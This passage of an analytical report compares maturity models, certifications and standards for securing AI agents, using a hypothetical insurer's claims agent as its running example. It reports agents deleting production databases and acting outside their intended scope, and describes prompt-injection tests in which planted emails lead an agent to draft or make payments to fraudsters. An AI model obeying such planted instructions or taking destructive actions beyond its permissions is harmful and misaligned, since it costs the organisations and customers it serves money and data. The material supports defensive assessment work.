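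Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues that an underwriter who puts a price on jailbreaks and data leaks will discipline companies faster than any framework document. This could happen eventually, but early premiums must rest largely on tests and judgement. Car insurers can price a young driver because they have data on millions of accidents, and nobody has a comparable record of claims for agents. If claims do accumulate, underwriters could check whether agents with certain safeguards cause smaller losses, a check that no maturity model for agents has had.

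According to Neely, AIUC has raised $40 million. It declares its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC too, because it runs the technical tests for every AIUC-1 certificate. If those tests miss one kind of attack, every certified agent may share the same weakness.

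Outside organizations are becoming more involved in the scheme. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* shows that the British standards company now audits operational controls for it. According to Intercom, more than 50 founding members joined a consortium that shapes the standard. Intercom is itself a founding technical contributor, and its customer service agent, Fin, holds a certificate. Companies commonly help write the standards they must meet, but buyers have more reason to worry about this when the scheme's owner also needs those companies as customers.

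In October 2026, the AICPA, the US accountants' body that governs SOC 2 reports, joined AIUC in offering a combined assurance certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The AICPA's backing gives AIUC-1 some of the authority it lacked as one startup's standard. It may also bring AIUC-1 to many more buyers, since buyers often already ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report. But the review is not fully independent if AIUC still tests agents that it helped to prepare.

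### When the insurer connects the agent

Suppose the insurer buys the supplier's claims agent in December 2026. The dates below are invented.

| What someone examined | Who examined it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's policies, roles and risk reviews | An ISO/IEC 42001 certification body | February |
| The agent's safeguards and their documentation | An AIUC-1 auditor chosen by the supplier | March |
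| The agent's response to attacks, in the supplier's own setup | AIUC | March, June and September |
| The agent with the insurer's files, tools and permissions | Nobody | Not yet |

In the supplier's setup, the agent drafted payments but had no way to send them. AIUC's testers planted an instruction to pay a stranger, the agent obeyed by writing a draft, and no money could move. The insurer now makes four changes:

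- It gives the agent access to 200,000 customer files.
- It connects the agent to its payment system.
- It lets the agent's account pay up to $5,000 at a time.
- It turns off human approval for payments below $1,000.

A planted email that led to a harmless draft in September could now lead to a $900 payment to a fraudster. The certificate would still be accurate, because it covered a different setup. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates can inform a buyer's checks but don't show that a particular use is well configured and controlled. All four of the insurer's changes fall under AIUC's list of changes that should trigger a reassessment.

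The insurer doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment. AIUC generally prefers a targeted one, provided the company can show which parts of the system a change leaves alone. The supplier's policy on training data, for instance, doesn't depend on the insurer's payment limit. The insurer should concentrate on what it changed:

- Send planted emails to a copy of the agent that has the real permissions and payment limits, with no real money behind it.
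- Ask the agent, as one customer, for details of another customer's claim.
- Try to get around the $5,000 limit with two payments of $3,000.
- Stop the agent halfway through a batch of payments and check that the rest don't go out.

AIUC suggests that the people who review these tests work separately from those who develop and run the agent. They could be the insurer's own staff, or outsiders if none of the staff have the skills. Someone should then record which version of the agent they examined, what they found, which risks remain and who decided to go ahead. The insurer stays responsible for that decision, whatever certificates the supplier holds.

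The contract should require the supplier to announce changes to the agent's model, instructions or safeguards. If the supplier switches to a new model in February, some of the insurer's December results may no longer hold. The insurer could also apply for an AIUC-1 certificate for its own deployment. Sigman describes AIUC-1 as a test of specific deployments and names insurance among the industries it suits. The insurer's business partners would learn much more from that certificate than from the supplier's.

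### Three security standards for AI in general

Formal standards bodies could also provide a common baseline. Three of their documents cover AI security, though none is specifically about agents.

| Document | Scope | Treatment of agents | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security requirements for AI models and systems | General; addresses indirect prompt injection | Published December 2025 |
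| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on threats specific to AI, for organisations that develop or use it | General; addresses prompt injection | Published October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act | A clause on generative AI, none on agents | Draft |

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It followed an April 2025 technical specification, which ETSI (2025) described as 13 core principles that expand into 72 "trackable" principles across five phases of an AI system's life. The audience includes developers, vendors and companies that operate AI. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks the standard addresses.

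EN 304 223 is the best candidate for a baseline the insurer could write into a contract now, because it is finished and sets requirements. However, a supplier can claim to meet it without any outside check, so the insurer still has to ask who verified the claim. The standard also has no maturity levels.

ISO/IEC 27090 was published on 14 October 2026, according to the record for ISO/IEC (2026). Its stated aim is to provide information that helps organisations understand, detect and mitigate threats to AI. The standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page of advice on each, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*. It is guidance and contains no requirements for an auditor to certify against, so a supplier that advertises "ISO 27090 certification" should have to explain what that means.

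ISO27001security also criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents and insiders. No attacker was involved when Replit's assistant deleted a production database, so an organisation could follow the standard's advice closely and still be unprepared for a similar accident. According to the same commentary, the scope excludes attacks by one AI system on another, so it might not cover an attacker who used the insurer's office assistant to send forged instructions to its claims agent. Work on the standard began in 2022, before many companies were connecting language models to their payment systems, which may explain some of these gaps.

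### The European draft and the AI Act's new dates

*prEN 18282*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is the draft most likely to acquire legal force. It supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. If the European Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, suppliers that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

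The draft covers five kinds of problem: data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to mislead a model, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. Much of this concerns training models, which the insurer leaves to its suppliers. One clause of about a page covers generative AI, including the language models behind agents.

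Its testing rules may be more useful for agents. They cover what should trigger a new test during a system's life, what testers should assume the attacker knows and how to set acceptance criteria. Reports of attack success rates often leave out these details.

The draft has two weaknesses for a company that runs agents. It leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so it may not cover an agent's excessive access to the payment system, even though that access determines how much a fraudster can steal. It also lets a provider use an alternative when a measure isn't reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies this in its documentation. That is sensible while methods are immature, but two providers could follow the standard and still have quite different safeguards.

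In Germany, the public enquiry on prEN 18282 ran until 15 July, according to DIN (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's record gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that AI standards can skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version. If prEN 18282 skips the vote, the first edition would not include a clause on agents that a reviewer requested during the enquiry.

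In July, the EU allowed more time for this work by postponing the AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Data Protection Report (2026) links the delay to the unfinished standards and gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A related standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, says the Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026.

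Many agents will not count as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not AI that settles motor claims. An agent that only recommends health premiums could therefore face stricter duties than a claims agent that pays out $5,000 at a time. The insurer may still apply the draft standard prEN 18282 to its claims agent, since the draft can also be used for systems that aren't high-risk, but the Act's high-risk rules probably won't require it to.

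Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before deploying it, make people accountable for it, apply technical controls and prepare its users. An assessor could check whether the insurer had restricted the claims agent's tools, decided which payments need a person's approval and tested the agent before release. The framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark, so the assessor would have to decide how much testing was enough.

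## Why none of the attempts has become the common measure

Suppose assessors apply eight of the schemes to the insurer on the same day in December 2026. The insurer knows of three agents, each with a named owner and its own account. It has a written AI policy but no governance committee, and its security team uses little AI. The claims agent's code refers payments above $1,000 to a clerk, though nobody has tested that step in actual runs. The coding agent runs commands without asking anyone. Staff check the agents' logs once a month.

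The insurer can document a 3 for Protect and a 2 for both Utilize and Govern, so its total on the SANS model is 2.35. The other results in the last column are also invented but consistent with these facts.

| Scheme | Unit of assessment | Levels | Evidence required | Assessor | Treatment of agents | Reliability or validity data | Pooled results | The insurer's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
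| SANS model | Organisation | 5 stages | Documents for any score above 2 | The organisation | Some questions mention them | Field assessments, no figures | Planned for February 2027 | Stage 2 |
| AISMM | Security programme | 5 levels in each of 12 categories | Listed for each objective | The organisation | Within general categories | Reviewers' comments, no figures | No | Level 3 for identity, Level 2 for governance, plus ten other levels |
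| OWASP grid | Each agent, set against the company's governance | 9 tiers by 5 levels | No fixed kind | The organisation | One of the two axes | None | No | One green cell, one yellow, one red |
| AgentStripes | One released agent | 0 to 7 stripes | Graded, from documents to independent tests | Developer, buyer or outsider | Its only subject | 27 of 30 levels repeated on the same evidence, 11 of 22 when most of the evidence changed | 30 public repositories, no companies | Two stripes for the claims agent |
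| MLCommons ladder | One agent product on one task | R0 to R5 | Benchmark results | Benchmark testers | Its only subject | None yet | Planned, by task | None, because no claims benchmark exists |
| AgentDojo | One agent under attack | None | Test runs | Anyone | Tests planted instructions | Safety benchmarks rank models differently | By model, not by company | 2% of planted emails trigger a wrong payment |
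| AIUC-1 | The agents a company submits | Pass or fail | Documents and attack tests | AIUC and an accredited auditor | Its only subject | No public figures | No | No certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | Pass or fail | Records of how the company manages AI | Certification body | One kind of AI among others | No figures for agents | No | No certificate |

No formula can convert a SANS stage into stripes, even though stage 2 and two stripes look like similar results. Suppose the insurer charters a governance committee, adds AI to its risk register and documents both. Its Govern score rises to 3 and its SANS total to 2.70, which is stage 3 if SANS rounds to the nearest stage. The claims agent still has two stripes and follows the instructions in 2% of planted emails, as it did before.

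Now suppose the insurer removes the clerk but doesn't change its governance. The claims agent fails the AgentStripes safety gate and drops to one stripe, while the SANS total can stay at 2.35. Either score can change without the other, so a business partner who knows one can't work out the other.

### The lesser-known models

Several other models are available, but none has become the common measure. OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment covers the whole life of an AI system, according to Cycode. The Accenture and SEI model grades AI adoption in general, so a company could raise its overall grade without making any agent safer.

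*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes Microsoft's adoption model as running from first experiments to "agent-first" operation. The model covers strategy, governance, technology and culture.

AI-ZTMM deals more directly with security. *An Action-Centric Zero Trust Maturity Model for Agentic AI Environments* (Mok, Jo and Lee, 2026) bases it on a model from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Zero Trust means checking every request, even those from inside the company's own network. AI-ZTMM extends those checks from what an agent may access to what it does. An organisation rates itself on four levels. Eleven experts helped refine the model in six monthly meetings, but no organisation has tried it.

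The Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model has five levels and 12 domains. *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) reports that simulated organisations at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at level 1, the most impressive result for any of these models. Acharya ran the simulation 750 times across five business scenarios and the five levels, which is 30 runs for each combination if they were divided evenly.

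A simulation shows what follows from the assumptions built into it, in this case about how much governance helps. The differences between levels were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but that only rules out chance variation between runs. Another 7,500 runs would probably lower the p-value without providing any evidence about real companies. Naik and colleagues list no other validation for the model.

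### Companies don't know which agents they run

An organisation can't grade its control over agents it hasn't found. In a survey of 202 technology and security leaders published in August 2026, 47% lacked a reliable agent inventory, even though many of their organisations had dozens of agents in production (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted the survey for Cequence, a security vendor.

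In the same survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% applied least privilege to their agents. At least 61% were therefore confident without applying least privilege.

The wording of a question can also change the result a great deal. In EMA's report, 54.5% of respondents required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, while another 32.2% required it but didn't enforce it consistently. About 87% of organisations would therefore pass a question about having the rule, but only 55% would pass one about enforcing it.

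Cequence benefits from alarming numbers. With 202 respondents, each percentage could be off by about seven points even in a random sample. The answers, including those about enforcement, are unchecked self-reports, so the real gap may be wider.

Other surveys point the same way:

- A study by Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, found that only 43% of organisations with agents there had completed a permission review, according to Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*.
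- In October, Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while 49% could audit every action. At least 21% therefore did the first without being able to do the second.
- In November, Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, covered a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI could act on its own.

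None of these studies independently checked companies' controls. Deloitte's 2026 survey was broad, covering 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries. *Context Engineering* (2026) reports that only 21% of companies had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte, like Cequence, has a commercial interest in the subject, though it sells advice rather than products. The lack of an accepted definition of "mature" for agents is a bigger problem, because two executives whose companies have identical safeguards could give different answers.

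Telukunta and colleagues gave much lower ratings when they scored 35 real deployments from public information. All 35 fell in the lowest band of the researchers' own five-level model. The 21% could still be right, because companies seldom publish details of their safeguards and anyone working from public sources will miss many of them. But a scale that puts every deployment in the same band can't help the insurer compare itself with its peers.

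Missing inventories are a serious problem for the SANS model, the AISMM and the OWASP grid. They don't explain why AgentStripes or AgentDojo hasn't become the common measure, because both grade an agent that the assessor already has. BSIMM also compared companies without a perfect list of their software.

### A higher level can mean more autonomy or less

The models also disagree about what maturity is. In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026), a healthcare organisation progresses from isolated tools towards coordinated, autonomous multi-agent systems. At Level 4, a central orchestrator sets the agents' priorities and resolves their conflicts, still under human oversight. Microsoft's model likewise treats wider use of agents as progress.

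If the insurer follows Cochran's principle of least agency and lets its claims agent only prepare payments, it becomes safer but may score lower on a scale that measures adoption.

Two models could produce the same rating in every area and still produce different totals. Telukunta and colleagues object to averages because a strong area can hide a weak one, so they give most of the weight in their own index to the weakest area. If the insurer scores 4, 4, 4 and 1 in four areas, its average is 3.25. With weights invented for this example, 60% for the weakest area and 40% for the average, its total is 1.9. A customer who saw only the two totals might think they described different companies.

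These differences rule out a conversion table, but they wouldn't stop one model from becoming dominant. For example, companies can use BSIMM to compare themselves with others even though level 3 means something different in SAMM.

### Scores expire before others can use them

Cycode argues that annual reviews are too slow for AI. More than 13,000 servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, appeared on GitHub during 2025. A company that scored itself early that year had little reason to look for them. Cycode sells continuous scanning, so it benefits from this argument, but the example supports it well.

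A score for a single agent can expire much sooner. An AgentStripes level lapses with the next release, and Naik and colleagues require a new assessment after twelve months even if there has been no release. If the insurer assessed its claims agent in January and a competitor assessed its own in October, the difference between their scores would partly reflect the date, because the competitor might have a newer model and face newer attacks.

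Organisational practices usually change more slowly than models. The insurer's rule that every agent needs an owner still applies when a developer releases a new model, although the list of owners may become outdated. Fast change makes attack success rates and certificates hard to compare, but it is a weaker reason for the lack of pooled results on governance.

### Incidents are common, but records of them are scarce

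Someone has to connect levels with harm to show that a higher level means better security. Harm isn't especially rare. In EMA's survey, 65% of enterprises had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation, and 35.6% had caught a near miss before it did material harm.

These numbers can't validate a maturity model, because they aren't linked to the organisations' maturity levels. "Outside its intended scope" could also cover very different events, from misfiling an email to paying a fraudster. Researchers would need to know what each agent did, which safeguards were in place and how much damage resulted.

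Testing whether companies at higher maturity levels have fewer harmful incidents would also require a fairly large sample. Suppose 29% of companies at a low level have a harmful incident in a year, and the rate at a higher level is half that. A study would need about 125 companies at each level for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test at the 5% significance level. The total of 250 is more than twice the 111 organisations behind BSIMM16, but a big insurer or a government could plausibly organise a study of that size.

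Better security may also make a company's incident record look worse. In EMA's survey, just over 46% of respondents couldn't easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days. If the insurer starts logging every tool call, it may discover wrong payments it used to miss. Its incident count would then rise, and a naive researcher could conclude that logging causes incidents.

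Mok and colleagues acknowledge that only long-term observation of organisations could show whether those at higher maturity levels have fewer or less severe incidents. Until someone does this, builders of maturity models can count the attacks their controls would cover, ask experts or run simulations, but none of these methods measures how much harm a higher level prevents.

### Publishers gain more from a new model than from testing an old one

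A maturity model can bring customers to its publisher. SANS Institute's *Secure AI Blueprint*, the plan behind its model, promotes the institute's training courses and calls SANS a "partner-of-choice" for organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance offers guided assessments to its members. Cycode quotes Rock Lambros as saying he is "allergic to maturity models that exist to sell the next assessment".

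Cycode thinks this suspicion is mostly wrong, and some evidence supports that view. OWASP gives its models away. Black Duck sells security products, yet BSIMM has provided useful comparisons for years. A commercial interest doesn't make a model bad, but it gives SANS and the Alliance little reason to retire their own models and recommend a competitor's.

Profit also can't explain why some organisations publish several schemes. OWASP released two maturity models within ten months. The Cloud Security Alliance released *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) in February, three months before the AISMM. The framework covers how organisations can advance an agent from its first deployment, while the AISMM grades a whole security programme. Both purposes are reasonable, but a company looking for one common measure has to choose between two documents from the same publisher.

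Researchers are similarly tempted to introduce new models. Mok, Acharya, Telukunta and Naik, some with co-authors, each did so instead of testing an existing model on real companies. A new model is easier to present as an original contribution than a finding that two assessors disagreed when applying an existing one. Developing one is also much cheaper than following 250 companies for a year.

### Nobody collects the scores

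BSIMM began with nine firms. A similar effort for agents could have started without hundreds of participants or perfect agreement on what agent security means. It mainly needs a fixed set of questions, assessors who apply them in the same way and a promise to keep individual answers confidential.

The first companies to join a pool of shared data get little in return, because they have few others to compare themselves with. They also have to reveal their weaknesses to whoever runs it. That would be easier if a neutral organisation ran the pool, though BSIMM shows that this isn't essential. The planned SANS survey may become the first substantial pool, but its averages would be wrong if the companies had missed half their agents, even if thousands took part.

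Some models aren't meant for comparing organizations. Mok and colleagues say that AI-ZTMM offers no quantitative benchmarking and isn't a certification scheme. The model may still help the insurer improve, but the insurer couldn't use it to see how it compares with its competitors, even if the model were widely adopted.

The lack of pooling is probably the easiest of these causes to remove, because pooling needs an organiser more than a scientific advance. The lack of incident records is harder to fix. It also matters more, because without those records even a model with thousands of participants could give high scores to the wrong safeguards.

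### Would existing security frameworks be enough?

Some people think the search for a new measure is mistaken. *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition* (Hale, 2026) argues that companies need to reframe what they already know, giving agents their own identities, controls and accountability. Zscaler's *Zero Trust for AI Agents* says companies need to apply Zero Trust with more discipline rather than invent a new security theory. Zscaler sells Zero Trust products, but many respondents to NIST also wanted the agency to extend its existing frameworks.

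Mok and colleagues provide a rough test of this view. They broke 38 documented cases of attacks on AI systems into stages and checked which ones CISA's existing Zero Trust model addressed. Of the 211 stages that an organisation's controls could reasonably affect, the model addressed 37.0%, partly addressed 3.3% and had no directly relevant control for 59.7%. Poisoned memory, for example, is a less familiar problem than stolen passwords.

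Yet 32 of the 41 functions in AI-ZTMM extend existing CISA functions, and the other nine are new. This supports adapting existing frameworks, though not using them unchanged. The insurer can give its claims agent a separate account without a new theory, but it also needs a control for cases where the agent uses that account to make an authorised payment because a stranger requested it by email.

The combined model's reported coverage of 84.4% deserves some caution. Mok and colleagues report that CISA's model addresses 78 of the 211 stages and AI-ZTMM another 95, for a total of 173, or 82.0%. The higher figure seems to count five partly addressed stages as fully addressed. More importantly, even when a model includes a control for an attack, the control may not stop it.

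Adapting existing frameworks also doesn't let companies compare their results. If the insurer and a competitor each adapt the same Zero Trust model, they may add different controls and define the top level differently. Companies would still have to agree on one adaptation, and someone would have to collect the results.

### Is it too early for a single standard?

Another objection is that adopting a single model now would lock in immature practice. The trial version of AgentStripes, for example, let an agent meet the prompt injection requirement with a weak safeguard. If regulators had adopted that version, companies might have spent a year building the safeguard just to earn the required rating.

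Making a maturity model compulsory doesn't guarantee accurate scores either. US defence contractors have to meet the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which lets some of them assess themselves. A company that could lose a contract over a low score has reason to interpret the questions in its own favour. In August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that contractors had admitted their rising scores might not be accurate.

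This is a strong argument against making any of today's levels a legal requirement, but a weaker one against a shared record of basic facts. It will still be worth asking whether the claims agent has its own account, even if someone invents a better defence against prompt injection.

Competing models may simply be normal in a young field. The SEI took about five years to produce the first full CMM, and BSIMM and SAMM both remain useful despite their different approaches. Most of the agent models are less than a year old. In December 2025, the engineering association IEEE approved a project to develop a standard for benchmarking agents, though Naik and colleagues were still waiting for its text in October 2026.

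Nobody yet knows which units of assessment or kinds of evidence will best predict harm, and having several models lets people try different ones. It would be unfair to call the field a failure for not having settled on one model. But competition between models only helps if users can find out which ones work, and so far there are almost no results to judge them by.

The CMM also had the advantage that the US government wanted to assess its own suppliers with it. No buyer of comparable size has yet asked its suppliers for a level on any model of agent security.

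## What a maturity model for agents would need to measure

No maturity model for agents has a record of predicting harm, so designers have to draw on other security research to decide what to measure. Researchers and insurance brokers have for years compared companies' security measures with the attacks those companies later suffered. Their results don't cover agents, but they show which kinds of question are worth asking.

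### Measuring how well a company uses a control

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 such studies, found that the most consistent predictors of incidents were how much of a company's system attackers can reach and how quickly the company installs security updates. It also concludes that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has the control.

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, is a good example. In one of the reviewed studies, it cut the risk of compromise for individual Microsoft accounts by 99%. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* found a much weaker effect for whole companies. The insurance broker matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims and other reported events. For each question, it divided the event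 rate among companies that answered "no" by the rate among those that answered "yes", so a ratio above 1 favours the control. The ratios for three questions about multi-factor authentication were 1.25, 0.85 and 0.84, but the ratio was 1.44 for companies that answered "yes" to all three. A company can truthfully say it uses the control and still leave some logins unprotected.

A later analysis measured how widely companies used a security control. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that breaches were 10% less likely with each 25-percentage-point rise in the share of computers running software that detects and responds to attacks. If those reductions compound, a company that runs the software on all its computers would be about 19% less likely to have a breach than one that runs it on half. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals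 Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports a sample of thousands of organisations. These are correlations, and companies that protect all their computers probably do other things well too.

An important control can also be useless for comparing companies if almost all of them have it. The highest score in Marsh's first study, 5.58, was for tools that keep enforcing secure settings, but 96% of companies had them. In a sample of 1,000 companies, only 40 would lack these tools. If 2% of the companies with the tools had an event, the score of 5.58 would rest on four or five events among the 40 without them.

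### Eight things to measure

Borah lists six requirements for any agent in production: its own identity, a named owner, permissions justified by its purpose, a credential that expires before the company would normally detect its misuse, a complete audit trail and a tested way to revoke its access within seconds. In 2026, CISA and partner agencies advised organisations to limit agents' autonomy and avoid giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

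Some of the requirements in the table below come from these sources, the benchmarks and the draft on Agent Reliability Profiles. "Published" in the last column means at least one of them contains the idea. The other requirements are inferences, as are all the numerical targets in the examples that follow.

| Dimension | Quantity | Evidence | How a company could game it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
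| Inventory coverage | Known agents as a share of the estimated total | Two independent searches | Base one search on the other's results | Inference |
| Identity and excess permissions | Share of agents with their own account; share of granted rights unused in 90 days | Records from the systems that grant access | Run a script that uses every right | Published requirement, inferred quantities |
| Tools and suppliers | Time to list every agent that contains a given component | A timed exercise | Find out the component in advance | Inference |
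| Limits on damage | The most a hijacked agent could take or destroy before someone stops it | Attempts to exceed the limits on a test copy | Cap each payment but not the total | Published requirement, inferred quantity |
| Human approval | Share of planted wrong requests that reviewers catch | Results of planted requests | Plant only obvious errors | Published |
| Traceable logs | Share of sampled actions that an assessor can trace to their cause | A sample from outside the agent's log | Sample only actions in the log | Published requirement, inferred quantity |
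| Stopping and undoing | Time from compromise to the agent's last action; share of its effects reversed | An unannounced drill | Rehearse on the simplest agent | Stopping published, undoing inferred |
| Resistance to attack | Attack success rate for each serious action | Repeated tests that include new attacks | Tune the agent to the old attacks | Published rate, inferred mix of tests |

An assessor should also give each result an evidence grade, as AgentStripes does.

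### How many agents has the insurer missed?

The insurer has so far counted three agents. Suppose it now searches for every agent its staff have set up, including small ones that sort a single mailbox. A scan of its logs finds 80 agents and a staff survey finds 60, with 40 appearing in both. The insurer therefore knows of 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 agents.

It can estimate how many it missed with a method that biologists use to count fish. The survey found 40 of the scan's 80 agents, or half. If it found half of all the agents in the company, its 60 agents imply a total of about 120:

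80 × 60 ÷ 40 = 120

Coverage is then 100 ÷ 120, or about 83%. This is a rough estimate. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 105 to 134 agents, which puts coverage between 75% and 95%.

The main assumption is that an agent missed by one search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Shadow AI probably violates this assumption. Suppose another 30 agents run on employees' personal laptops, where the scan can't detect them, and their owners don't report them in the survey because they fear a ban. The calculation still gives 120, but the true total is 150 and coverage is only 67%. The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap will be small if the scan mostly finds agents the insurer built and the survey mostly finds ones it bought.

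The insurer can check the 83% against a third source. If expense claims reveal 20 agents and only 10 of them are among the known 100, the insurer should doubt that figure.

Coverage is also easy to inflate. The insurer might send staff the scan's list and ask them to confirm which agents they use. If they confirm 60 and add none, the formula gives 80 × 60 ÷ 60 = 80, and coverage appears to be 100%, even though the insurer would know of 20 fewer agents than in the original example.

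A maturity model needs to measure coverage because the other seven measures describe only the agents a company knows about, and a reader needs to know how many are missing. Coverage is a poor measure on its own, however. Borah calls it the wrong metric, because a company can list 94% of its agents' identities without knowing what those agents can reach.

### Unused permissions

Suppose the claims agent has 40 rights in the insurer's systems and has used ten of them in the past 90 days, so the unused share is 75%. The insurer checks for rights that the agent needs only occasionally, such as access to a year-end report, and removes 28 of the 30 unused ones. The unused share falls to two out of 12, or 17%.

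The agent is now safer, but a low share doesn't prove it is safe. One of the ten rights in use might let it read the entire customer table, even though it looks up only one customer at a time. Another might let it pay any account. A fraudster who hijacks the agent needs only those two rights. The insurer should also record how many files each right opens and how much money it can move.

The measure can even improve during an attack. An intruder exploring the agent's access would use rights the agent had never needed, which would lower the unused share.

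Borah warns about another misleading improvement, moving a permanent password from a settings file into a secrets manager (a program that stores credentials securely). This makes the password harder to steal, but a hijacked agent can still do everything it could before.

Short-lived credentials have a similar limit. If the insurer usually takes three days to notice a stolen key, a key that expires after an hour will normally be useless by then. But a hijacked agent can request a new key when the old one expires.

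### What one bad component or payment could cost

An annual review of suppliers would have done little against the backdoor in LiteLLM, since the compromised version was available for only three hours. A better measure is how quickly the insurer can identify every agent that contains a particular component. An assessor could pick a component at random, time how long the insurer takes to list the agents that contain it, and check that list against the software the agents are running. For the office assistant, that time would include waiting for the vendor to reply.

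Limits on damage are easier to put into numbers. Suppose the claims agent can pay up to $5,000 at a time and make 20 payments an hour, and the insurer takes three hours to stop it. A fraudster could take

$5,000 × 20 × 3 = $300,000

A daily cap of $20,000 on the agent's total payments would reduce this figure to $20,000 without changing the model. Testers should try to get around the cap on a copy of the system, for example by splitting payments or using a second agent. For the coding agent, the equivalent figure is how much data it could delete beyond recovery.

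A maturity model would need to measure whether the people who approve an agent's actions notice errors. Hsu and colleagues' idea is to plant incorrect payments and count how many the reviewer catches. If a clerk catches 18 out of 20, the catch rate is 90%, but with so few payments the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The insurer can narrow this range by combining results from several months.

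An organization could also cheat by planting a fake bill that any clerk would notice, such as $90,000 for a windscreen, or by classifying most payments as routine so that nobody has to approve them. A maturity model should therefore also measure the share of money paid out without review.

### Tracing, stopping and undoing

To test the logs, an assessor could take 50 payments from the insurer's bank statement and ask which agent made each one, what the agent had read beforehand and who had authorised it to pay. If the insurer can answer for 45, its result is 90%. The sample has to come from the bank because a sample drawn from the agent's log would leave out any payment missing from that log. Borah adds that the logs must go to a system that the security team uses to detect attacks.

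The time taken to stop an agent should count from the moment of compromise. In a real incident nobody may know when that was, but in a drill the tester can record it. Suppose a tester simulates a hijack without warning the security team. The alarm sounds after 25 minutes, someone responds ten minutes later, and revoking access takes one more minute. The total is 36 minutes, but an insurer that timed only the revocation would report one minute. If queued payments still go out after access is revoked, the measurement should continue until the last one.

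Some effects can't be reversed. The insurer might recover most of a wrong payment through its bank, but it can't recall a customer's medical report from a stranger's inbox. Recovering deleted data depends on having a backup that the agent can't reach. *Five Key Considerations for Securing Agentic AI* (Pironti, 2026) cites the PocketOS incident of April 2026, in which an agent deleted an organisation's entire production database. A drill should therefore include restoring data from backup, and the maturity model should measure how much data was recovered and how long it took.

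### Attack tests that stay comparable

An attack test could stay both current and comparable by combining old and new attacks. Suppose the insurer's testers reuse 500 secret attacks every quarter and also write 500 new ones after studying the current agent. If the success rate of the old attacks falls from 4% to zero while that of the new ones stays at 4%, the developers have probably tuned the agent to the old attacks, and the testers should replace some of those.

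The result should also include the number of attempts and a score for useful work, and should separate wrong payments from less serious actions.

### Combining the results

Suppose an assessor scores each of the eight dimensions from 0 to 4, and the claims agent gets a 4 on seven of them and a 0 for limits on damage. Its average is 3.5. A business partner would probably consider that excellent, although a single successful email attack could empty the insurer's account.

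Telukunta and colleagues provide some evidence that agents fail in several places at once. They classified 51 of 62 documented failures as involving more than one layer of control, such as the agent's own guardrails and human supervision. In their separate study of 35 deployments, 28 scored 0.25 on three layers and 0 on the fourth, which covers interactions between agents. These 28 deployments averaged 0.19 across the four layers but scored 0.075 on the index, which gives most weight to the weakest layer. Raising the fourth layer to 0.25 would lift their index score to 0.25, so operators have a reason to improve their weakest layer.

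A simpler option is to set minimum requirements, so that an agent can't reach a level if it falls short on an essential dimension, however well it does elsewhere. Naik and colleagues cite a 2017 precedent, the ML Test Score for machine learning systems, which takes the lowest of four section scores as the overall score so that a team can't neglect any section. This is stricter than the SANS caps, which let a company finish one stage above its weakest pillar.

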